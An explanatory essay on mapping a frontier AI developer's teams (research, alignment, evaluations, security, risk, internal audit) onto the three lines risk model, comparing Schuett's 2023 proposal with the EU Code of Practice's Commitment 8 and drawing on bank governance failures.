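# Mapping frontier AI lab teams onto the three lines of defense

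## The three lines and the teams of a frontier AI developer

The three lines model divides the work of managing risk within an organization. Many people still use its older name, the three lines of defense. The first line is made up of risk owners, who run the activities that create risks and are accountable for keeping those risks acceptable. The second line is made up of risk overseers, who advise the owners, monitor them and challenge their judgment, but don't run the activities themselves. The third line is internal audit, a unit outside management that tells the board whether risk management works.

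Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also have to decide who is responsible for managing a risk and who checks that work. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) describes how these companies could adopt the three lines model. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a similar division of duties. Applying the model requires deciding which line each existing team's work belongs to.

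The model's origins are unclear. Schuett mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control, and thinks it first appeared explicitly probably in 2003, in either a report by Britain's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl. It became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators who had seen risk management fail across the banking industry began to recommend it.

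### Governing body, management and internal audit

The best-known versions come from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. Its 2020 paper, *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, describes three parties. The governing body, usually the board of directors and its committees, answers to shareholders and other stakeholders for overseeing the organization. It decides how much risk the organization will accept, gives management the authority and resources to pursue the organization's goals, and sets up internal audit. Management pursues the goals and manages the risks that come with them. Internal audit examines how well management does this and reports its findings to management and the board.

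In a bank's mortgage business, for example, the first line is the managers who approve loans. They bring in the business and are accountable if too many borrowers default. The second line is the credit-risk specialists, who help design the lending rules, track defaults and object when a branch lends too freely. The third line is the internal auditors, who check on the board's behalf whether the rules and objections affect the loans the bank grants.

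Both the loan managers and the credit-risk specialists belong to management, even though part of the specialists' job is to disagree with the managers. IIA reasons that the specialists' support and challenge are part of how management reaches its decisions. A specialist who helped write the lending rules, and then argued about a large loan until the terms changed, has helped shape that loan. IIA therefore describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". A company can still give them some distance, for example by having a chief risk officer report directly to the board, and the law requires an arrangement of this kind in some regulated financial institutions. But the first line stays responsible for managing the risk throughout, even when a loan manager has asked the credit-risk department for its opinion.

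"Challenge" here means questioning a risk owner's judgment with enough knowledge and standing to change the decision. An overseer whose comments on a plan the owner can safely ignore provides support at most.

Several arrangements keep internal audit independent. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, who leads the unit. The board also approves the audit plan and its budget, and can meet the executive without managers present. Auditors have free access to people, resources and data. They make no management decisions, and to avoid reviewing their own work, they decline to give assurance (an independent judgment for the board) on any activity they are or recently were responsible for. If the chief audit executive also runs the compliance program, a qualified third party has to assess compliance instead.

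Such double duty is common. In the September to November 2025 survey behind the IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, 32% of 3,070 respondents said their head of internal audit oversaw or held responsibilities in at least one second-line function.

Schuett stresses that internal audit is the name of a particular organizational unit, not of every audit that a company's own staff carry out. A team of engineers that audits a model is not internal audit unless it also has the independence described above. In a footnote, IIA notes that some organizations have further third-line roles, such as inspection, investigation and "evaluation". The Chartered IIA's *Explained*, a guide from the profession's British body, adds that internal audit should provide assurance that any such role is truly independent of management. At an AI developer, "evaluation" usually means testing a model, and the use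 of the same word does not show that the testers are independent of management.

The numbering can also mislead. People in all three lines work at the same time. A risk does not pass from the first line to the second when the first fails to stop it.

### From departments to roles

The IIA's earlier version, from 2013, tied the lines more closely to departments. Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, quotes its definition of the second line as "the various risk control and compliance oversight functions established by management". It listed financial control, security, risk management, quality, inspection and compliance as examples, so someone drawing up a mapping could more or less assign a department to a line by its name. According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from a risk-software company, the 2013 diagram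 also showed senior management apart from the first two lines, and the IIA corrected this in 2020 by placing both lines inside management.

In its 2020 paper, IIA replaced the list of departments with aims on which second-line work might focus, such as legal compliance, information security or quality assurance. It now described the lines as "a useful differentiation in roles" and not as parts of an organization's structure. A company may separate first- and second-line roles or blend them, and one team, or even one person, may hold both. Internal audit must stay separate, because its assurance counts as independent only if it takes no part in management's decisions. IIA also dropped "defense" from the model's name, on the grounds that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves (IIA, 2020).

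At an AI developer, a single team may both build a safeguard and advise others on theirs. The 2020 version allows for such a team, but a team's name no longer shows which line it belongs to. Marks, a long-standing critic of the model, uses information security as an example. Security staff do first-line work when they design and operate controls, and second-line work when they supply expertise and challenge. Marks suspects that so many functions now fit the second line that the model has stopped being useful, and asks what decision by a board or a senior manager it would change. It is fair to ask the same of any mapping, since one that changes nobody's authority, reporting line or duties only labels the teams.

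Marks also recalls IIA leaders saying that they meant the 2013 version to explain internal audit and its relations with management and other providers of assurance or oversight. They had not intended it as a governance framework for organizations to adopt, but many adopted it anyway.

On July 8, 2026, the IIA replaced the 2020 paper with a new Statement of Position, written mainly for boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), an accounting firm's summary, describes the core structure as unchanged, with a longer treatment of accountability, independence, coordination and overlapping responsibilities. A mapping based on the 2020 text should not need redoing because of the new statement.

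### Adoption and evidence

Surveys suggest that the model is widespread, though each has limitations. IIA's *A Global View of Financial Services Auditing* (2015) reports on the largest, which had 14,518 participants in 166 countries. Schuett puts the share who said their organization followed the model at 75%. That percentage is based on fewer than 14,518 people, because response rates varied by question and it excludes people who did not know the model. Those people were probably more likely to work at organizations that did not use it, so the true share was presumably lower.

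A second survey covered 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Schuett reports that 88% of them had implemented the model, as had 96% of those at financial institutions. Schuett dates the survey to 2021, but it must be older, because Bantleon and colleagues (2020) had published their analysis of it in *Coordination challenges in implementing the three lines of defense model* by September 2020.

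The most recent figure is from the IIA's late 2025 survey, in which 72% of 3,235 internal audit and risk professionals said their organization used the model to define roles between the second and third lines. That question is narrower than the one from 2015, so the two percentages do not show a decline.

All three surveys went to people who work in internal audit or risk management, so they could not cover companies without such staff, which in 2023 included many AI developers. Schuett found that medium-sized AI research labs usually had no internal audit team and, based on public information, did not seem to have adopted the three lines model. The big technology companies appeared to have internal audit functions, but Schuett found no mention of the model in their filings with the US securities regulator or other publications.

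There is little evidence on whether the three lines model works. By effectiveness, Schuett chiefly means that risks are reduced to an acceptable level, that managers and directors know the main risks, and that the company complies with the rules on risk. Schuett's 2023 review found no high-quality study showing that the model achieves any of this. Some studies cover only internal audit. In one, Carcello and colleagues surveyed 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited ones. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. This is encouraging, but the study measured perception in a small sample and tested only one of the three lines. A study of Denmark's 500 largest companies comes closer to testing the model. It links first- and second-line practices to better financial performance, but this doesn't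 show that they reduce harm.

Schuett offers three explanations for the gap:

- Researchers cannot feasibly assign companies at random to one structure or another, so robust evidence is hard to collect.
- The model is flexible by design. Two companies that both claim to follow it may have arranged their staff quite differently, which makes comparison difficult.
- Practitioners care mainly about financial performance, and scholars who want their work to seem relevant have a reason to study that instead.

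The indirect evidence for the three lines model is mixed. Scandals and crises occurred at organizations that used it, though they may have implemented it badly. Its lasting popularity counts slightly in its favor, though habit could also explain that. In the IIA's 2025 survey, 90% of 2,867 respondents reported some benefit from coordination between the second and third lines, most often better coverage of risks. However, the respondents were audit and risk professionals assessing their own field, and the survey did not measure whether failures became less frequent.

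Even good evidence from banks might not apply to AI companies. Schuett points out that AI companies focus unusually heavily on research, and that AI creates a broader range of risks than most products do. The remaining argument is that a mapping is plausibly useful. When several teams share a risk, each may assume that another is dealing with it, and assigning duties deliberately should expose some of those gaps. This seems a sound reason to attempt a mapping, but it doesn't justify telling a board that the company is safer because it has one.

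### What the teams do

Frontier developers name and divide their teams differently, and a small company may combine groups that a large one keeps separate. The kinds of work vary less, and they are easiest to see by following a model from its first training run to its users.

Research teams design and train the model. They choose its architecture, data and training methods, and run experiments to find which approach is worth scaling up. Their leaders decide which projects go ahead, so they strongly influence what new abilities the company creates.

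Alignment teams study models, train them to behave as intended, and test whether they do. Some of their work is open-ended, such as research into why a model deceives its users. Other work directly changes the model being sold, such as further training on people's ratings of its answers. Schuett counts this training among the available mitigations (measures that lower a risk).

Evaluations teams measure what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, they give it relevant tasks and try to draw out its full ability, which is called elicitation, so that the test does not understate what it can do. Executives use the results when deciding whether to release the model and with what protections.

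Product teams turn the trained model into something people can use, such as a chat application, a coding agent or an interface that other companies' software can use to call the model. They choose the features, plan the launch and often decide which customers get access first. Users and revenue are the usual measures of their success.

Trust-and-safety teams deal with misuse of the product. They write the rules on what users may do, operate filters that catch forbidden requests, and investigate and close abusive accounts. Much of their work begins after release, when they see how people actually use the product.

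Security teams protect the company's systems, including the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters or account checks. Security teams therefore restrict access to the weights, watch for intruders and test the company's defenses by attacking them.

Policy teams follow legislation, answer government consultations and explain the company's position to officials. In many companies they also help write public commitments on safety, such as what Schuett calls responsible scaling policies, which set conditions for developing and deploying more capable models.

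Legal teams interpret the laws that apply to the company, draft its contracts, and handle disputes and regulators' inquiries. Sometimes a lawyer writes an opinion and leaves the decision to others, and sometimes a launch needs the lawyer's approval.

Companies formed most of these teams to build models, sell them, study them or handle a particular kind of external problem. They designed few of them to own or oversee risk, and team members may not see either as their job. Schuett observed in 2023 that technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams rarely thought of themselves as responsible for risk management, while the risk management teams at big technology companies dealt mostly with business risks such as lawsuits and reputational damage. Suppose a new model can give real help to someone planning a cyberattack. Researchers created the ability, the alignment team trained the model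 to refuse such requests, the evaluations team measured how often it complies, trust-and-safety staff run the filter, and a product manager decides who gets access. Even if they all do their jobs well, the company may still have nobody responsible for the risk as a whole.

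## Two published templates: a 2023 proposal and the EU Code of Practice

Two published templates can serve as starting points for a mapping. Schuett's paper, released as a preprint in December 2022 and published in a journal in 2023, contains an organization chart of a sample AI company, with most of its boxes assigned to a line. Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice sets out who in a company should oversee, own, monitor and give assurance on risk. Schuett's paper covers teams in more detail, while the Code concentrates on executives and the board. Neither has a clear place for an evaluations team, and alignment appears only in Schuett's chart, in a single box.

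### Schuett's organization chart

Schuett's chart has the shareholders at the top, along with a board of directors that has a risk committee and an audit committee. The chief executive and the other senior officers are below them, and most of these officers head their own branch.

Two of these branches make up the first line. The chief technology officer oversees product development teams through managers such as a head of consumer products. The chief scientific officer oversees research teams through managers such as a head of alignment. Responsibility for risk passes down each branch. At a big technology company, it ends with the manager who develops a particular AI product or, if AI is only one part of a product, with whoever leads the work on that part. At a research lab, it ends with the senior researcher in charge of a project.

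Schuett thinks splitting ultimate responsibility between two or more executives is often unwise because it dilutes that responsibility. But a frontier model usually moves from the scientific officer's branch to the technology officer's. A company that copies the chart therefore has to decide which of them is accountable for a given model and when accountability passes to the other. The launch date seems the natural time for this handover, though staff may have been using the model internally for months by then.

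The first line does most of the hands-on work of managing risk. Its staff identify risks, for example by searching incident databases or working through scenarios, then estimate how likely and how serious they are, and reduce them. Schuett's list of mitigations includes protecting the model's weights from theft, restricting the publication of dangerous research, and giving customers access only through an interface, without releasing the weights. The chart has no box for a security or trust-and-safety team, but this list places much of their work in the first line.

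The second line also has two branches, a risk management team led by a chief risk officer and a legal and compliance team led by a chief compliance officer. Both teams draft policies and templates, run training, and track indicators such as the number of incidents or the share of staff trained. The chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and is the single point of accountability for the risk management process. The first line remains accountable for the risks themselves.

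Schuett advises big technology companies to extend their existing risk management teams to cover AI's risks to society. A separate AI risk team seems less desirable to Schuett because it could blur who is responsible. In 2023, most medium-sized labs had no risk management team to extend. Schuett names one exception, OpenAI's Preparedness team, which was newly formed to assess catastrophic risks from the company's models. Other labs could set up a team or give the duties to people elsewhere in the company.

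The chart marks legal and compliance as possibly first line. If the lawyers only advise, for example by writing opinions, they are second line. If they are responsible for making sure the company complies, they are first line.

The third line is the internal audit team under a chief audit executive. Auditors can interview research leads, sit in on development meetings, and look for flaws in important policies. They should also assess how the company has implemented the three lines model. Schuett argues for internal audit mainly because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, so they need an independent ally inside the company. Outside auditors can't fully replace an internal team, because they may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive information from them, and their audits usually cover a single point in time.

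An ethics board could take on third-line duties, usually alongside internal audit. Schuett gives Microsoft's Aether Committee and Meta's Oversight Board as examples of ethics boards, and says that to serve in the third line, a board would have to be part of the organization but independent of management. A committee of executives, or of staff who report to them, would not qualify.

### Should safety and policy teams be in the second line?

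Schuett's most debatable advice is that companies "should arguably avoid" giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams, although these teams could take them on. Schuett's reason is that they rarely see risk management as their job. If a company assigns them such duties anyway, Schuett suggests workshops to make them aware of their wider responsibility.

This reason is weaker than it looks, because it concerns how staff saw their jobs in 2023, not whether they know enough or are independent enough. A company can change how a team sees its job by writing the duty into job descriptions and judging people on how well they carry it out. Schuett also recommends giving big technology companies' risk management teams more responsibility for AI, although this too would go beyond their usual work, which is business risk. At a frontier developer, a risk manager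 may well find it harder to learn about AI than a safety researcher would find it to learn a new kind of job.

The criticisms of the three lines model that Schuett reviews include a reason to put safety researchers in the second line and a reason to be cautious about it. In a 2015 paper on financial institutions, Arndorfer and Minto observed that second-line staff often lacked the skill to challenge the first line properly, which favors using safety researchers. If a research lead maintains that a new model can't help with a cyberattack, a technical safety team is more likely than a compliance department to notice that the test was too weak to support that claim. Arndorfer and Minto also warned that second-line staff who work too closely with the people seeking profit can adopt their attitude to risk. A safety team that shares managers, deadlines and bonuses with the researchers it checks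 is exposed to the same pressure, and this is a better reason for caution than the one Schuett gives.

So it seems reasonable to treat Schuett's advice as a default. A company can depart from it and place a safety team in the second line if the team has an explicit duty to challenge and enough distance from the people it challenges. Without these, the team would not perform the second line's role, even if the organization chart placed it there.

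### Evaluation work in all three lines

Evaluations appear in Schuett's text under each of the three lines:

- In the first line, staff use model evaluations, perhaps focused on dangerous capabilities, to estimate how likely and how serious a risk is.
- In the second line, specialists contribute technical expertise. Schuett's examples include knowing how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and how best to red-team a safety filter, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses.
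- In the third line, auditors can commission an audit of the model and its training data. They can also engage a red team, before or after launch, to find out whether the first two lines missed a relevant risk.

All three lines could involve the same test, though the people involved would have different reasons for running it and different duties afterward. Suppose a company wants to know how much its new model helps with cyberattacks. The research group runs a set of hacking tasks and uses the scores to decide which safeguards to build. A second-line specialist objects that the elicitation was poor because the model lacked ordinary hacking tools, and has the group rerun the tasks. An auditor later hires outsiders to repeat the test and compares their result with the one the board received.

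For this reason, knowing that a team runs evaluations is not enough to assign it to a line. One team also cannot do all of this work on the same model. If the auditors asked the company's only evaluations team to repeat its own test, the board would receive a self-review presented as assurance.

### Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice

The Code's Safety and Security chapter (available on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page) covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act defines, roughly, as large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the chapter's obligations.

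Measure 8.1, the part of Commitment 8 on responsibilities, distinguishes four of them and gives detailed terms for each:

- Oversight of risk management belongs to a specific committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership belongs to executives who also run the core business activities that may create the risk. The examples are a Head of Research and a Head of Product. They delegate parts of it to the managers of particular research areas or products.
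- Support and monitoring belongs to at least one other executive, such as a Chief Risk Officer or a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework".
- Assurance belongs to someone such as a Chief Audit Executive, a Head of Internal Audit or a relevant sub-committee, with support from an internal audit function or its equivalent and, where appropriate, from outsiders.

The last three correspond closely to the first, second and third lines, and oversight corresponds to the governing body's role. Under the Code, owners are also responsible for managing the response to serious incidents, so a trust-and-safety or security team that handles such an incident is doing part of the owner's job, whichever executive it reports to.

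Under the detailed terms, a risk owner has to run the activities that create the risk. A company therefore can't make a chief safety officer the owner of all AI risk if that person has no part in research or products, and the head of research can't hand over ownership of the risk while still running the research.

The Code leaves companies more choice over assurance. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that companies can choose how to structure and staff the function. A company can hire its own auditors, contract the work out, or combine an in-house chief audit executive with outside specialists. The paper also describes assurance at frontier developers as largely limited to technical testing and security certificates, with little evidence that it covers the companies' governance.

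The Code has lighter terms for small and medium-sized enterprises and for slightly larger firms, which the EU calls small mid-caps. A single board member can be primarily responsible for oversight. At least one executive has to support and monitor risk management, but the wording for these firms does not repeat the ban on that executive also running research or products. Instead of setting up internal audit, the board can periodically assess risk management itself, for example by approving the company's review of its own safety framework.

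Two further measures affect whether the mapping works in practice. Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with a risk responsibility. Without enough computing power, an evaluations team can't run a model enough to draw out its full ability. Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture. One of its example indicators is that staff who assess risk are sufficiently independent and have incentives to assess it without bias.

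### What the separation rule covers

Under the separation rule, the executive responsible for support and monitoring "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. Otherwise, the person who needs a model to launch on time would also monitor whether it is safe enough to launch.

A vice president who maintains the safety framework clearly breaks this rule if they also lead the training of new models, and clearly doesn't if they run the evaluations team instead. The case is less clear if they run the alignment team. Some alignment research changes the model that the company sells, but its purpose is to make the model behave as intended, so it is debatable whether it counts as a core business activity that may produce systemic risk.

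The rule is also narrow because it restricts only executives. It allows the monitoring executive's staff to spend most of their week helping the research group, and it does not specify whom the executive reports to. Schuett's chart is stricter about reporting, since its chief risk officer reports to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive. If a company follows only the Code's wording, its monitoring executive could have no route to the board except through a chief executive who is eager to launch.

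### Risk assessment under two headings

The Code defines ownership as managing systemic risks, including the processes for assessing them, but its description of support and monitoring also includes "conducting risk assessments". Since the Code describes model evaluations as integral to risk assessment, its text supports placing an evaluations team under the head of research, under the chief risk officer, or partly under each.

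One way to reconcile the two passages is to make the owner responsible for having a sound assessment process and acting on its results, while the monitoring executive's staff carry out the assessments. This keeps the testing away from those who most want a reassuring answer. But the monitoring executive is also supposed to monitor the assessment process, and so would be judging their own staff's work. The separation rule does not prevent this, because running evaluations doesn't count as running research or product development. Internal audit or an outside assessor would have to examine the evaluations instead.

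The Code requires lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, and a full assessment at least before the company places the model on the EU market. Another option is for research staff to run the lighter tests and the monitoring executive's staff to do the full assessment. That seems workable, but Measure 8.1 does not assign the two kinds of assessment separately, so the company would have to write down the division itself.

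### How binding the terms are

Measure 8.1 requires companies that sign the Code to define the four responsibilities clearly and allocate them in a way that suits their structure. The job titles and the separation rule belong to a more detailed arrangement, which is one way to meet this requirement. A signatory that follows all the detailed terms, as appropriate for its models' risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the Measure. If a signatory's head of research also monitors risk management, the company loses this presumption but can still argue that its arrangement is good enough.

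Signing is voluntary too. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by other appropriate methods, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that signatories can withdraw at any time. The Commission did find the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance, in an opinion of August 1, 2025 described in CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

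The terms still have some force in practice. When the European Commission enforces the rules against signatories, it focuses on whether they adhere to the Code. Signatories must also describe how they allocate responsibilities in the safety framework they provide to the Commission's AI Office, so officials can compare that allocation with the detailed terms. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 and sent companies its first formal requests for information three weeks later. A signatory that departs from the separation rule may be asked to explain why.

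### The templates side by side

The table compares the two templates by team. "Silent" means the template does not assign that team a place, even if it covers some of the team's work.

| Team or body | Schuett | Code of Practice, Measure 8.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | First line, under the chief scientific officer | Ownership, for example under a Head of Research |
| Product | First line, under the chief technology officer | Ownership, for example under a Head of Product |
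| Alignment | Head of alignment in the first line; technical safety teams could do second-line work but arguably should not | Silent |
| Evaluations | Silent on the team; evaluation work in all three lines | Silent on the team; risk assessment under both ownership and support and monitoring |
| Trust and safety | Silent on the team; preventing misuse is first-line work | Silent on the team; managing mitigations and serious incidents is part of ownership |
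| Security | Silent on the team; protecting the weights is first-line work | Silent on the team; managing mitigations and serious incidents is part of ownership |
| Policy | Could do second-line work but arguably should not | Silent |
| Legal and compliance | Second line; first line if responsible for ensuring compliance | Silent |
| Risk management | Second line, under the chief risk officer | Support and monitoring, for example under a Chief Risk Officer |
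| Internal audit | Third line, under the chief audit executive | Assurance, for example under a Chief Audit Executive |
| Ethics board | Could share third-line duties if independent of management | Could oversee risk management and receive assurance, if suitable and independent |
| Board committees | Oversee management; the audit committee is internal audit's main audience | Oversight |

The templates agree on where research, product, risk management and internal audit belong, and a mapping that places any of them differently needs a good explanation. They differ on ethics boards. Schuett would let an ethics board help provide assurance, while the Code mentions councils and boards among the bodies that might receive it. A company could give its board either role, but a board with both would be reporting to itself.

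For executive roles, the Code is the better starting point because regulators may check a company against it. Schuett's proposal is more useful for roles below that level, where the Code mentions only "relevant operational teams" and the managers of research areas and products. Many companies had not reached either template's level of detail by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave nine of 12 companies a score of 25% or less for how clearly their frameworks defined who owns risk.

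### Guidance since the Code

The AI Office can issue guidance on the Code and is due to review it at least every two years. It also chairs a taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the Code. The taskforce's July 17, 2026 meeting covered the Safety and Security chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, offers companies sample wording in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The draft is based mainly on the Code and includes a part on risk responsibility for a hypothetical developer.

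*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* is the most relevant document for a mapping. DG CNECT, the Commission department that contains the AI Office, published it on October 28, 2026. It examines how to interpret Commitment 8 and what companies should do first, concentrating on Measure 8.1 on the grounds that companies most need clarification there. It interprets each term using its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and the term's purpose, and notes how the measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with practical recommendations, including a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

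The report does not change the Code's text, so the detailed terms are still one presumed way to comply. But a company that has signed the Code should go through the checklist before it settles its mapping, especially if it plans to put evaluations and monitoring under the same executive.

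## How to decide which line a piece of work belongs to

Sources that agree on the three lines model can still disagree about which line a whole team belongs to. Schuett would usually keep technical safety teams out of the second line. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which cites Schuett for its version of the three lines, allows technical safety and security teams in the second. Neither answer can suit every company, because a "technical safety" team may train models to refuse requests at one company and review other people's tests at another.

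Banks have also had trouble deciding which line some work belongs to. For *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis*, Zhivitskaya (2015) conducted 61 interviews and spent 17 weeks inside major financial institutions in London, and found that compliance was hard to place. The term covered both first-line work, such as checking a new client's instructions before they take effect, and second-line work, such as setting compliance policy and making sure that others carry it out. According to the Risk.net article *The three lines of defence*, many banks, including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander, later revised their frameworks by adding intermediate lines or assigning people by activity instead of function.

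Sorting tasks first and teams afterward is therefore better. A usable entry in the task list names an action and who uses the result, such as "runs hacking tasks on each new version of the model and sends the scores to the head of research". "Evaluations" is too broad, because the same test can serve any of the three lines depending on who uses the result. The best way to compile the list is to ask staff what they did for the last launch, including work that nobody formally assigned. Asking them which line they belong to is less useful. None of the first-line employees Zhivitskaya spoke to described themselves as the first line, and many did not know what the term meant.

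### Six questions to ask of each task

The questions in the table draw on the IIA's definitions, Schuett's proposal, the Code of Practice and the failures that critics found in banks, but none of these sources presents them as a test.

| Question | What the answer points to |
|---|---|
| Does the task create or change the model or product? | If yes, first line |
| Does whoever does it decide whether a risk is accepted? | If yes, first line, unless the board has kept the decision for itself |
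| Does it judge someone else's work? | If yes, second line, or third if it gives the board independent assurance |
| Who sets the budget, pay and computing allowance of those who do it? | The owner of the work they judge: first line, whatever their title. A separate executive: second line. The board: third line |
| Can they reach the board without management's consent? | If no, they cannot be third line. If yes, they may be third line or a well-protected second |
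| Would they be judging their own work? | If yes, the result is self-review, and someone else has to provide the challenge or assurance |

Some risk work gets a "no" to the first three questions, such as giving advice, running training or drafting templates. This is second-line support.

The questions about changing the product, accepting risk and judging others help determine which line a task belongs to. The questions about money, board access and self-review help determine whether the people now doing the task are suited to that line. For example, if a group reviews the research department's safety tests but the head of research sets the group's budget, the task belongs to the second line but the group isn't independent enough to do it. The company can have another executive set the group's budget, or it can treat the group's reviews as the research department's own quality control and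 find someone else to challenge the tests.

When an overseer can delay a launch, who accepts the risk depends on who makes the final decision. If a risk officer can delay the launch only until the chief executive has heard an objection, the chief executive still decides, and the officer's work stays in the second line. The officer has begun to own the risk if the launch decision rests on the officer's signature.

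### The failures behind the questions

Several of the questions come from what went wrong at banks that already had three lines. *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) traces the failures partly to pay, because banks rewarded first-line staff more for meeting financial targets than for controlling risk. UBS nearly collapsed after losses on US mortgages in 2007. Its investment bank had built up large positions in mortgage securities, while general reports to top management understated the exposure. Arndorfer and Minto suggest keeping bonuses small and paying them only to people who have met a control objective.

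Overseers' pay can create the same problem. At an insurance company where Zhivitskaya observed the risk staff, part of first- and second-line employees' bonuses, often half, depended on the company's results. A new chief risk officer and the human resources department then tied the second line's bonuses to personal performance alone. One senior employee disagreed, arguing that good challenge improves the company's returns and risk staff should share in them. That argument is reasonable for returns over many years, but a single launch can raise this year's results and cause harm later. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many frontier AI experts also hold equity in frontier AI companies. An overseer whose bonus doesn't depend on company results may still have a strong financial interest in launching on time if they have a large shareholding.

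Another failure was that overseers were too close to the business. Arndorfer and Minto observe that most risk management functions formally reported to the board but were more likely to report to senior managers day to day. A company answering the questions about budgets and board access should therefore go by what happens in an ordinary month, not by the organization chart. An overseer who has the right to address the board but has never used it may not really have that access.

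Responsibility could also become diffuse. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, report the argument that spreading responsibility for risk across the lines reduces accountability, and ask whether the system gives a false sense of security. A British parliamentary commission had been harsher in 2013. Zhivitskaya quotes its conclusion that the model had blurred responsibilities and that risk, compliance and audit officers had lacked the status to challenge front-line staff. To guard against this, one named person should be responsible for accepting each risk. If the company can name only "the launch group" or "research and safety together", it has found a gap in its arrangements and should fix it before sorting anything else.

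### Skill and information

Two of the failures that critics describe could still happen even with good answers to all six questions. One is lack of skill. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale, held unauthorized positions for more than a year before the bank discovered them in 2008. Arndorfer and Minto recount that the back office and risk control departments noticed irregularities and made several inquiries. Those departments asked questions, as their role required, but when Kerviel answered untruthfully, they did not press him hard enough to expose the false answers.

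The other is that overseers may see only what the owners show them. One of Zhivitskaya's interviewees expected the model to fail wherever the first line "keeps its files and mouths closed". At an investment bank that lost heavily on US mortgage securities, the board had received figures for the bank's exposure after subtracting hedges (positions meant to offset losses). Those hedges protected the bank only against modest price falls, so the board needed the larger figure, before subtraction. An AI overseer who receives a filter's average success rate without the records of individual tests could be similarly misled.

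When a task involves judging others' work, a company should also ask whether the reviewers understand that work well enough to find a flaw in it, and whether they can get the underlying data without going through its owners. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory guidance on model risk management* combines several of these requirements under the name "effective challenge". Under the guidance, challengers should have expertise, sufficient independence, and organizational standing and influence. The guidance covers the models that banks use, for example to estimate losses.

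People disagree about how much weight structure deserves compared with skill. The current US guidance for banks, introduced on April 17, 2026 in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), gives skill more weight than before. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, the previous guidance covered separate reporting lines and pay in detail. In the new text, the quality of validation (the checking of a model) depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

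This is a fair warning against judging a mapping by its reporting lines alone, but an AI developer still has good reason to ask about pay and budgets. The guidance still requires sufficient independence, and American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too novel and fast-changing. Banks also have supervisors who can inspect a review and judge its rigor. Where nobody outside the company can do that, reporting lines and pay are among the few signs of independence that a board can easily check.

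### Is the model at fault, or the way companies use it?

Schuett accepts that the critics have found real shortcomings but argues that they do not call the whole model into question. On this view, the results depend mostly on how a company implements the model, so companies should ask how to implement it well. Daisley, McGuire and colleagues make a similar case about banks in *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, a note from the consultancy Oliver Wyman. They argue that institutions get poor results because they adopt the model in a "half-hearted way".

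The reply works well for some of the failures. The model doesn't require a bank to pay traders for revenue alone or to hire risk staff who cannot follow a complex trade. The third line at UBS also failed in execution. According to Arndorfer and Minto, the internal auditors examined the critical mortgage desk and found weaknesses in its controls, but took months to finalize their report. Faster auditing would have helped, and UBS could have achieved it without changing the model.

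It works less well where overseers depend on others for information. The model puts overseers outside the activity they oversee, so they will usually know less about it than its owners do. Moving them closer gives them more knowledge but makes it harder for them to stay independent. Interviewees in a 2020 article in the magazine Enterprise Risk described this difficulty with risk staff who work inside the first line. Zhivitskaya adds that all the units ultimately report to the chief executive, even when they have extra reporting lines to board committees, so their independence may be less real than it looks.

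Diffuse responsibility stems partly from how a lab implements the model and partly from the model itself. A lab can name one owner for each risk, but the model is designed to have several groups watch the same risk, so each group can relax because the others are watching.

The reply is also hard to disprove. After any scandal, a defender of the model can say that the company implemented it badly. *Operational risk and the three lines of defence in UK financial institutions* found no single common understanding of the model among the institutions it covered, which makes that claim even easier to make. To make the reply testable, a company has to write down beforehand what good implementation would look like. Its answers to the sorting questions can serve as this record. If an overseer fails despite having separate pay, real access to the board, enough skill and direct access to data, the failure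 counts against the model.

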